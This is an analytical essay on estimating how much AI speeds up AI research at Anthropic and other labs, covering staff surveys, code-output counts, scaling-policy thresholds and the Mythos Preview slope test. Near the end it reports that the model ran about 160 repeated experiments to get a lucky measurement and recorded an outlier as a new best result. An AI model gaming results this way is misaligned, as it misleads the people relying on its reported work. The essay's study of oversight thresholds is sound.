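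For its next model, Anthropic asked about replacing researchers and about productivity in separate surveys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as it had done the previous time, but it left the answers unchanged. It asked a wider group of technical staff, in what METR describes as a 130-person Slack poll, to compare their productivity with "zero AI assistance". The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x.

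| Survey | Respondents | Statistic | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at Work, 2025 | 132 | Typical reported gain | About 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median | 2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Mean | 2.52x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 | Geometric mean | About 4x |

Better models probably explain part of the rise, but Anthropic also changed the respondents, the answer scale and the type of average it reported, so the table doesn't show a reliable trend.

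Anthropic published more about the Mythos Preview survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points to an extreme gap between what staff thought the model could already do and what they considered likely within three months. They gave it almost even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks by then, and thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. Most still didn't expect it to replace an entry-level employee entirely. These answers take into account expected improvements to the surrounding software, so they are forecasts and give little information about the present speedup.

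### What the 4x could mean

Greenblatt objected that Anthropic hadn't defined the Mythos Preview figure. The phrase "relative to zero AI assistance" specifies only the tools in the comparison case. The 4x could be a serial or a parallel labor acceleration, or a speedup on last week's tasks. It could even mean that AI did three quarters of the work, by some measure such as lines of code.

The 4x figure would be as radical as it sounds only if it meant serial labor acceleration. Greenblatt's own guess for that is 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would agree more with 1.5x than with 4x. He put the earlier Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x, so by his estimates Mythos Preview made staff about 1.19x as fast as they already were with Opus 4.5. He stressed that all these guesses were imprecise. They rest partly on conversations with Anthropic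 employees that outsiders can't check.

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys report their speed on the tasks they now do. In METR's own survey, the medians for value were about half to two thirds of the median for speed. Applying the same proportions to a speed answer of 4x gives a value gain of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. That would explain much of the gap between 4x and Greenblatt's 1.55x even if everyone judged their own speed correctly, though Anthropic staff may choose their tasks differently from METR's respondents.

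An estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggests a smaller effect. In a podcast released in February 2026, he estimated that coding models gave a 15% to 20% speedup overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before. The median answer in the company's Opus 4.6 survey that month was 2x. If Amodei meant overall AI progress, Greenblatt's conversion implies a labor acceleration of roughly 1.45x to 1.6x. Amodei spoke before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its staff, so his estimate doesn't directly contradict the 4x, but such a large jump in two months would be surprising.

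The timing of the poll may have raised the answers too. Staff first got access to Mythos Preview on February 24, and Anthropic published the results on April 7, so nobody outside the early testers had used it for more than six weeks. People who have just received a new model tend to think of the slow tasks that now go quickly, and take longer to notice the tasks that haven't sped up and now hold them back. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in the model's first weeks, when staff credited it with several major research contributions that proved, on closer inspection, to be real but smaller or different from what people had first thought.

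Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say how seriously it took the result. Greenblatt also wanted precise estimates from senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and ideally for an outside group to survey every AI company with the same questions. He would rather hear from employees who had thought hard about the definitions than from an unbiased sample of staff. He later welcomed the extra detail in the Opus 4.7 card.

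METR also wants careful definitions, but recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who might be less biased than staff judging themselves. Managers don't see how each task gets done, though, and under Greenblatt's proposal, employees who follow AI forecasting closely may already have a figure in mind. The confusion among the four AI 2027 respondents suggests that both proposals are right to put respondents' understanding of the question ahead of sample size. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct a misreading that many respondents share.

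### How much to correct the answers

The best evidence that these surveys overstate AI's speedup comes from METR's early 2025 trial, whose participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that measured both believed and actual speedup in the same group. Public surveys generally report larger speedups than field experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools could explain some of the difference.

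It isn't obvious how to apply the trial's result to other surveys. One method adds 40 percentage points to the reported time. A person who reports a 2x speedup is claiming to need 50% of the time they would have needed without AI. This method raises that to 90%, which is a speedup of 1.11x. The other method treats the error as proportional. Developers in the trial thought they took 80% of the time they would have needed without AI but actually took 119%, so this method divides every reported multiplier by about 1.49.

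| Reported speedup | Adding 40 points to the time | Dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.90x | 0.94x |
| 2x | 1.11x | 1.34x |
| 3x | 1.36x | 2.02x |
| 4x | 1.54x | 2.69x |

The first method turns Anthropic's 4x into almost exactly Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x, but only by coincidence. It can't produce a figure above 2.5x, even for someone whose work takes no time with AI, so it must fail as tools improve. The second method is more plausible for large speedups. If the 4x was an answer about speed, combining the second method with the earlier conversion from speed to value gives about 1.3x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's estimate.

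Neither correction is safe to apply mechanically, because the error came from a small group of experts who used tools that are now obsolete and estimated time rather than value. People may judge the effect of AI agents more or less accurately than they judged that of the tools of early 2025. Still, a survey answer of 1.4x seems to be weak evidence of any speedup, while an answer of 3x or 4x probably reflects a real speedup of uncertain size.

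Fading memory can also bias these estimates, in a direction that is harder to predict. METR's respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used AI for programming for 19 months and AI agents for seven, so in early 2026 most could still remember working without AI. Newer researchers will have no such experience to recall. As memories fade, people may imagine the old way as slower than it was because they forget the shortcuts they used, or as faster because they forget its frustrations.

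Some survey questions don't require respondents to estimate a multiplier. OpenAI, for example, asked its researchers how much of their team they would trade to keep their agents. METR asked people how much salary they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries and because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. It suggests that future surveys make the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Those respondents would then have recent experience of working without AI, but only of the baseline in which they lose it now.

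METR also wants to survey the same people again. If it does so in March 2027, it can compare what they report then with the 2.5x they forecast. It can also compare their new recollection of March 2026 with the 2x they reported at the time. A large change in the recollection would show that their idea of working without AI had shifted, even if the question was worded the same way.

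## Output counts compared with a company's own past

A company can calculate a multiplier from its own output records by dividing how much people produce now by how much they produced before they had useful AI. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or imagination. Its before-and-after baseline is the simplest form of expected-progress baseline, so the ratio also reflects any changes in the company's staff and compute.

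The best-known figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the company's engineers merged 8x as much code per day into its shared codebase as they had in earlier years. The essay gives the earlier period as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. Using 2024 or 2021–2024 gives the same baseline, because lines per engineer per day stayed constant over those years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline slightly, since output began to climb that year and reached 2.5x the earlier level by the fourth quarter. If output averaged 1.6x over 2025, the 2021–2025 average would be 1.12 times the 2021–2024 level, and 8x that average would be about 9x the 2021–2024 level.

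The four flat years make this baseline more convincing than most. Anthropic's staff and compute grew a lot between 2021 and 2024, but code per engineer didn't rise, so the company's growth alone probably doesn't explain the later jump. The baseline is also close to a no-AI baseline for coding. Engineers were copying short snippets from chatbots by 2023, but Claude's share of merged code was still in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025.

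The 8x is an average, although the essay attributes it to "the typical engineer". Kwa points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it doesn't measure the median contributor's output. If nine engineers out of ten produced 4x as much code and the tenth produced 44x, the average would also be 8x. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

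### From code to research

Kwa's note of July 2026 tries to work out how much more research 8x as much code implies. He wants the serial labor acceleration, which he calls researcher uplift. He begins by assuming that each new line is worth as much as an old one and that AI helps only with code. His simplest model is another Cobb-Douglas function, this time combining two kinds of work instead of labor and compute:

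Research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. If code grows by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The uplift is 1.87x if β is 30% and 4.29x if it is 70%, and it falls below 2x if β is less than a third. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

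He does vary the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. With σ for the elasticity and g for the speedup in code per hour, the uplift U is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g. The company published total code per person, which also depends on how many hours people now spend coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the growth in code, M, is related to the other quantities by

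M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

For example, with an elasticity of 2 and a coding speedup of 4.83x, the first formula gives U = (0.5 × 4.83) + 0.5 = 2.91x, and the second gives M = 4.83² / 2.91, or about 8. Coding has become so productive that researchers now spend 83% of their time on it instead of 50%. They code for 1.66 times as many hours and produce 4.83 times as much per hour, so their total coding output is about 8 times as high.

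Kwa repeats this calculation for other elasticities, each time finding the coding speedup that would produce 8x as much code.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The coding speedup varies enormously with the elasticity while the uplift hardly changes, because two effects offset each other. At a low elasticity, researchers have little use for extra code and move much of their time to other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce 8x as much code. At a high elasticity, they spend nearly all their time on code, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the 8x increase.

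### Why the answer is stable at 8x

The two effects cancel this neatly only when code output has grown by about 7.4x. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The expression in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At 8x it is only 0.08, so the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. Kwa calls this a fun mathematical coincidence. Putting other values of M into his formulas shows how much this narrow range depends on M being close to 7.39.

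| Elasticity | Uplift if code grows 2.5x | 8x | 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72x | 2.75x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 1.58x | 2.83x | 7.1x |
| 2 | 1.45x | 2.91x | 13.5x |

The first column matches Anthropic's count for late 2025. If the count keeps climbing, the method will become less useful, because at a count of 50x the uplift could be anything from under 4x to over 13x.

The 8x figure also limits how low the elasticity can be. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double the code output of a researcher who used to split the week evenly between the two. An elasticity below 0.5 would mean that people code more than 23 times faster but spend less than 17% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. But this argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they produce code that research doesn't need, 8x as much code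 is possible at any elasticity, and other work could still be a severe bottleneck.

### Routine and critical code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

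If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, producing 8x as much code requires a 22.6x speedup on low-stakes code and a 2.8x speedup on high-stakes code. Most of the new lines are then low-stakes, so the value of all code grows by about 6.2x instead of 8x, and researcher uplift falls from 2.83x to 2.49x. Kwa thinks low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, which gives uplifts from 2.66x down to 2.33x. These estimates are less stable than the earlier ones, since changing how easily one kind of code replaces the other moves them by up to 11% at one end of the range and 17% at the other.

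All these figures leave out any help AI gives with other work. If AI made that work 1.3x as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

Anthropic says the code count is consistent with the 4x from its March 2026 staff poll, though it expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It says the 4x concerned the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. In the quarter of the poll, code per person was 5.8x its old level, which gives an uplift of 2.41x in Kwa's simplest model. The model would give 4x only if AI also made all the other work about 2.8x as productive.

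The estimates in staff polls have since risen much further. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as a speedup of the whole company.

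### How the uplift could be below 2x

The most measurable problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22x and 2.57x as many lines with it. Kwa takes 1.83x as a central estimate, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8x by 1.83 to correct for the extra lines leaves about 4.4x as much code, and his model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

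Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the count by much more than 2x. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was at 2.5x, so the later rise to 8x can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with longer AI code. Kwa's impression is also that the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones. But this argument doesn't guarantee an uplift above 2x. If the whole increase to 2.5x had come from longer code, real output would have grown by 8 / 2.5 = 3.2x, and the simple model would give an uplift of 1.79x. Kwa also grants that code could become more bloated as people run out of time to read it.

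Code quality matters as well as length. According to Anthropic, many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. If they were right, the count for late 2025 overstated the gain at that time, and part of the real gain came later.

Some of the new code also comes from Cadillac tasks, which people would never have done by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. His model accounts for some of this, because each extra line is worth less than the one before. But people may produce far more of this code than the model predicts. He suggests that an hour spent writing such code by hand should be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of normal coding, since AI speeds up most people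 by less than 25x on it.

In a more useful case, Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. As with other Cadillac tasks, the fixes were probably worth less than four years of a person's time, and they may have done little for research.

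Raw counts of public code can grow quickly. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Few people would conclude from this 14-fold increase that the world was developing software 14 times faster.

Finally, researchers may not divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may write more code because it has become fun, it is convenient, or company policy encourages it. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as AI gets better, whereas the extra length of AI code is closer to a constant factor.

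He finds these three explanations (longer code, barely useful code and poor use of time) plausible, but thinks their effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2x. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5x. Under Greenblatt's conversion, even the simple model's 2.83x would make research only about 1.77x faster.

### Who counts as a contributor

Dividing output by the number of contributors removes the effect of a larger staff, but not of changes in who is on it. Those changes can distort the count in the same way that talent substitution distorts a comparison with current staff. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months as a contributor.

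In an invented company, 60 regular programmers each write 10 units of code a week and 40 occasional contributors each write one.

| What changes | Contributors | Total code | Code per contributor | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 640 | 6.4 | 1x |
| The 40 occasional contributors stop | 60 | 600 | 10 | 1.56x |
| 100 salespeople start, writing 2 units each | 200 | 840 | 4.2 | 0.66x |

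Nobody's speed has changed in any row. In the last row, AI may be the reason the salespeople can program at all, in which case a real benefit shows up as a slowdown. Kwa thinks the number of contributors is unlikely to have shrunk enough to explain much of the 8x. If new people without much programming experience have joined, the count understates the gain among the original programmers. Hiring people who are unusually good at directing agents would make the count overstate that gain.

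Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's first trial, agrees that a 2x uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5x as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. In the simple model, that would be an uplift of about 1.6x. He is also more worried than Kwa about whom the average covers.

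Claude checked the mathematics in the note, but no second person did. The appendix appears to contain an inconsistency. It assumes that researchers divide their coding time in the most valuable way, but its rule for dividing the time maximizes its formula for value only if low-stakes code took exactly half of coding time before AI. Adjusting the formula to fit the rule raises the range from 2.33x–2.66x to about 2.4x–2.8x. Correcting for longer code then lowers it to about 1.9x–2.1x, so Kwa's conclusion still holds. The disagreement with Rush is about the data, and Anthropic could settle much of it by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they actually use.

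### The share of code that AI writes

Other company figures give AI's share of current work without comparing it with anything. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Without AI, people would write some of that code themselves and so produce more than the remaining 20%, which means the figure doesn't show that AI makes them five times faster.

Take a team that used to write 100 lines a day. An 80% share for AI is compatible with very different totals.

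| Lines people write | Lines AI writes | AI's share | Total compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 1x |
| 50 | 200 | 80% | 2.5x |
| 100 | 400 | 80% | 5x |
| 160 | 640 | 80% | 8x |

The 5x reading is correct only in the third row, where people write as much code by hand as before and all the AI-written code is additional. Even then, 5x is the increase in code, which corresponds to a research uplift of 2.24x under Kwa's simple model.

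In the first row, AI has only taken over existing work, so the benefit is the time saved. If the team spends half of a 40-hour week coding, handing over 80% of that work saves at most 16 hours. The week's work then takes 24 hours, a speedup of 1.67x. If directing and checking the AI takes half as long as writing the code did, the saving falls to eight hours and the speedup to 1.25x. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic cites the law and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

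The last row, which combines Anthropic's two figures, implies that engineers type more code by hand than in 2024, which is surely wrong. If code per person is 8 times its old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what each engineer used to write in total. The explanation is probably in a footnote to the essay, where Anthropic notes that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated material. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

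That difference shows another weakness of turning shares into speedups. Dividing one by the human share gives a speedup of 5x when the AI share is 80%, 10x at 90% and 20x at 95%. A better method of attributing lines could therefore double the supposed speedup, by raising the measured AI share from 90% to 95%, even if the work hadn't changed.

### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents a broader measure, an index meant to show how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates different tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

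| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the work, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved |

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

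The index tracks change over time but has no comparison case without AI. If a company used to do 100 tasks a month and AI takes the lead on 26 of them, the share is 26% and the number of tasks is unchanged. If people keep all 100 and AI leads 35 new ones, the share is still about 26% (35 out of 135), but the company completes 35% more tasks. The new tasks may be ones nobody considered worth doing before. At AL4 a person still supervises, so the index doesn't measure how much human time each task takes.

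The rise from under 1% to 26% still shows that the kind of work people hand over has changed quickly. It fits with what METR heard when it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. Infobae reports that staff said research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

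METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI use caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. This figure is easy to confuse with Claude's share of the code, but unlike that share, it depends on a judgment about how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR considered the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

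## The pace of AI progress compared with the pace expected

A speedup estimate can also start from the capabilities of finished models instead of the work that goes into them. The forecaster measures how fast AI capabilities are growing, compares that with an expected pace, and estimates how much of any difference AI caused. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 24. Progress is 24 / 15 = 1.6 times as fast as the old trend. If AI assistance caused six of the nine extra points and a larger computing budget caused the other three, the index would have risen by 18 points without AI. The speedup from AI is then 24 / 18 = 1.33x.

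The 1.6x figure comes directly from the record, but the 1.33x figure is only as reliable as the judgment that AI caused six of the nine extra points. If AI caused two of them, the speedup is 1.09x, and if AI caused all nine, the speedup is 1.6x.

### Anthropic's changing threshold

AI companies use comparisons like this to decide when AI research has become automated enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set the threshold at one year in which the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35x a year by multiplying 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for post-training (improvements made after the main training run). Two such years give 35 × 35 = 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded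 to about 1,000x.

The 3x for post-training was an informal estimate, and squaring the yearly figure magnifies any error in that estimate. Two average years amount to about 550x if the true value was 2x, and about 3,500x if it was 5x.

This version of the threshold also applied regardless of what caused the acceleration. If algorithms and post-training kept improving at their usual combined rate of 8.4x a year, a company could have crossed it by using about 150 times as much training compute as the year before. If training compute instead grew at its usual 4.2x, algorithms and post-training together would have had to improve 2.7 times as fast as usual. That would have taken about 6x serial labor acceleration, by Greenblatt's conversion.

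In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* changed the threshold to a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which made the AI itself the cause of the speedup. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or only researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace of progress.

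The April revision also changed the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets the threshold at double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", and adds the condition that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

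Anthropic revised the comparison again in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a pace of progress double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In the invented cases below, the average pace of 2018–2024 is 1, and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI is 1.3. For the July version, the table gives the lower of the two ratios.

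| Situation | Pace now without AI | Pace now with AI | 2025 version | April 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much more compute and modest help from AI | 1.6 | 2.1 | Crossed (2.1x) | Not crossed (1.3x) | Not crossed (1.3x) |
| Research gets harder and AI makes up for it | 0.6 | 1.2 | Not crossed (1.2x) | Crossed (2x) | Not crossed (0.9x) |
| AI greatly speeds up research | 1.0 | 2.8 | Crossed (2.8x) | Crossed (2.8x) | Crossed (2.2x) |

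Outsiders can estimate the historical average from public data, but a company can reach twice that pace just by buying chips. The April baseline removes that problem, though it compares real progress with a pace that nobody can observe. It also counts the situation in the middle row as a speedup, because AI matters a great deal there while progress is hardly faster than it used to be.

That situation led Anthropic to change the threshold in July. It decided that steady or slowing progress should not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because a steady trend might well continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at a growing pace. Anthropic admits that this has been difficult to define in a workable way.

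The July baseline is again largely historical. One exceptional model can't raise it, because the fast pace has to last for three generations, and nothing can raise it once AI contributes significantly to every generation. But someone has to decide how much help counts as significant, and setting that threshold too high would let recent, faster progress into the baseline. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the expected rate excludes AI's help. If it includes the help Anthropic already expects from AI, that half of the test gets harder to pass as AI improves.

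### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's comparisons

OpenAI's "Critical" level requires progress to take one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This is a 5x acceleration, far more than Anthropic's threshold. How much of it must come from AI depends on what else has changed since 2024. If growth in staff and compute had already made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI would need to contribute a further 3.3x. If progress without AI had slowed to 0.7 of its 2024 pace, AI would need to contribute 7.1x.

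OpenAI's lower "High" level compares researchers with their own 2024 baseline, so a company could reach it without any visible change in the pace of progress.

Google DeepMind's safety framework compares progress with "historical rates". The phrase alone doesn't specify which years to average, and the choice matters if progress has already sped up. Suppose the pace since 2024 is 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average. Doubling the recent pace would then make it three times that average.

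### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study that METR published soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about an even larger acceleration. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

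To compare an old model with a new one, METR asks how much more compute a team would have needed to match the new model using the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. At Anthropic's average of 35x a year, the factor over six years is about 1.8 billion. Nobody could test this directly, and no single benchmark covers models that far apart. The definition therefore relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge how much economic value each model could produce.

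The median specialist gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups considered faster growth in physical compute unlikely and thought post-training was the part most likely to speed up. If training compute keeps growing 4.2x a year, a threefold overall acceleration would require algorithms and post-training to improve about 4.3 times as fast as usual.

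Participants also gave forecasts for hypothetical test results. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median forecast would be 20.5% for specialists and 18% for superforecasters. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups, though nearly all of the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. Either the specialists already expected AI to reach that level, or they doubted that doing so would speed up progress much. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

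The answers are hard to interpret because participants seem to have had different events in mind. Specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, but the superforecasters were split on this. METR also described the acceleration in two ways. The formal question used 2018–2024 as the baseline, while the study's introduction described each year bringing as much progress as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. If progress in those three years was 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, the introduction describes a 4.5x acceleration over the formal baseline.

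The formal question also didn't ask whether AI would cause the acceleration, so even a perfect forecast would give the odds of fast progress without showing how much of it came from AI. METR considers the results only suggestive because there were so few participants and they sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

### The slope test for Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed public comparison of actual and expected progress, for Mythos Preview. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmark results into one score per model. The method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores don't match the public ones.

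Anthropic then plotted the scores of its own models over time, leaving out any model that didn't beat all the earlier ones. Using each of the last three models before Mythos Preview in turn as a breakpoint, it fitted one straight line before the breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratios ranged from 1.86x to 4.3x.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
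|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

The ratio is much higher with Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint because the later line covers only the 61 days between the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. At 67.4 points a year, the index rises by about 11 points in that time, a gain that would have taken 8.6 months at the earlier pace. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9x. A company's release schedule can therefore change the apparent acceleration a lot when the period is this short.

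The scores are also uncertain. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model like Mythos Preview precisely, so its score has large error bars and could rise or fall with a different reasonable selection of benchmarks. Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models, and describes the ratio as relatively stable. Elsewhere in the same system card, it says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods. Both statements can be true if every check showed some bend, but they give little support to any particular ratio.

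A ratio of 2x also means twice the pace of progress only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. And because the test covers only Anthropic's models, Anthropic would appear to accelerate just by catching up with a competitor. The test shows fairly clearly that Mythos Preview was better than the company's own trend predicted, but whether the pace had doubled depends on the breakpoint.

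### What caused the bend

Part of the range was above 2x, so Anthropic's conclusion that it had not crossed its threshold depended on what had caused the gains. Its most direct argument was that human researchers were responsible for the gains it could identify. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

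Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret, although it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews are also better at establishing who had an idea than how long it would have taken to develop without AI. For example, a researcher may come up with a method alone and then use AI to write the code for testing it. If using AI made the code ready two months sooner, part of the acceleration came from AI even though the idea was human. The size of that part depends on whether the researcher was waiting for code or for experiments.

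Anthropic also argued that the test is backward-looking. Even if AI caused the bend, the help must have come from earlier models, because Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was assessing, did not yet exist.

Greenblatt thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce an even larger one. He raised the objection in a footnote published by Redwood Research and called it a minor or moderate issue. He is right about its implication for the threshold, which also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects. But the objection matters only if earlier models caused much of the bend, which Anthropic denied.

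The other arguments concerned Mythos Preview itself. One was that the 4x from the staff survey was, in Anthropic's view, too small to double overall progress. Another was that the model's supposed major research contributions turned out to be smaller on closer inspection. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became less clear how much credit the model deserved once Anthropic reconstructed the full timeline. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

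The main reason for Anthropic's decision was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model ran about 160 extra experiments on an optimization task, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. Anthropic reasons that, because so much talent and compute already goes into AI research, a dramatic acceleration would need either AI that could replace many senior researchers or extreme ability in a few core areas, which staff would probably notice.

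That argument makes a doubling seem unlikely but provides little evidence about smaller effects. AI could have made progress 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast without replacing anyone. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and the decision was based on a qualitative judgment by the executive responsible for the policy.

### The models after Mythos Preview

The next model didn't continue the jump. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that slope, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

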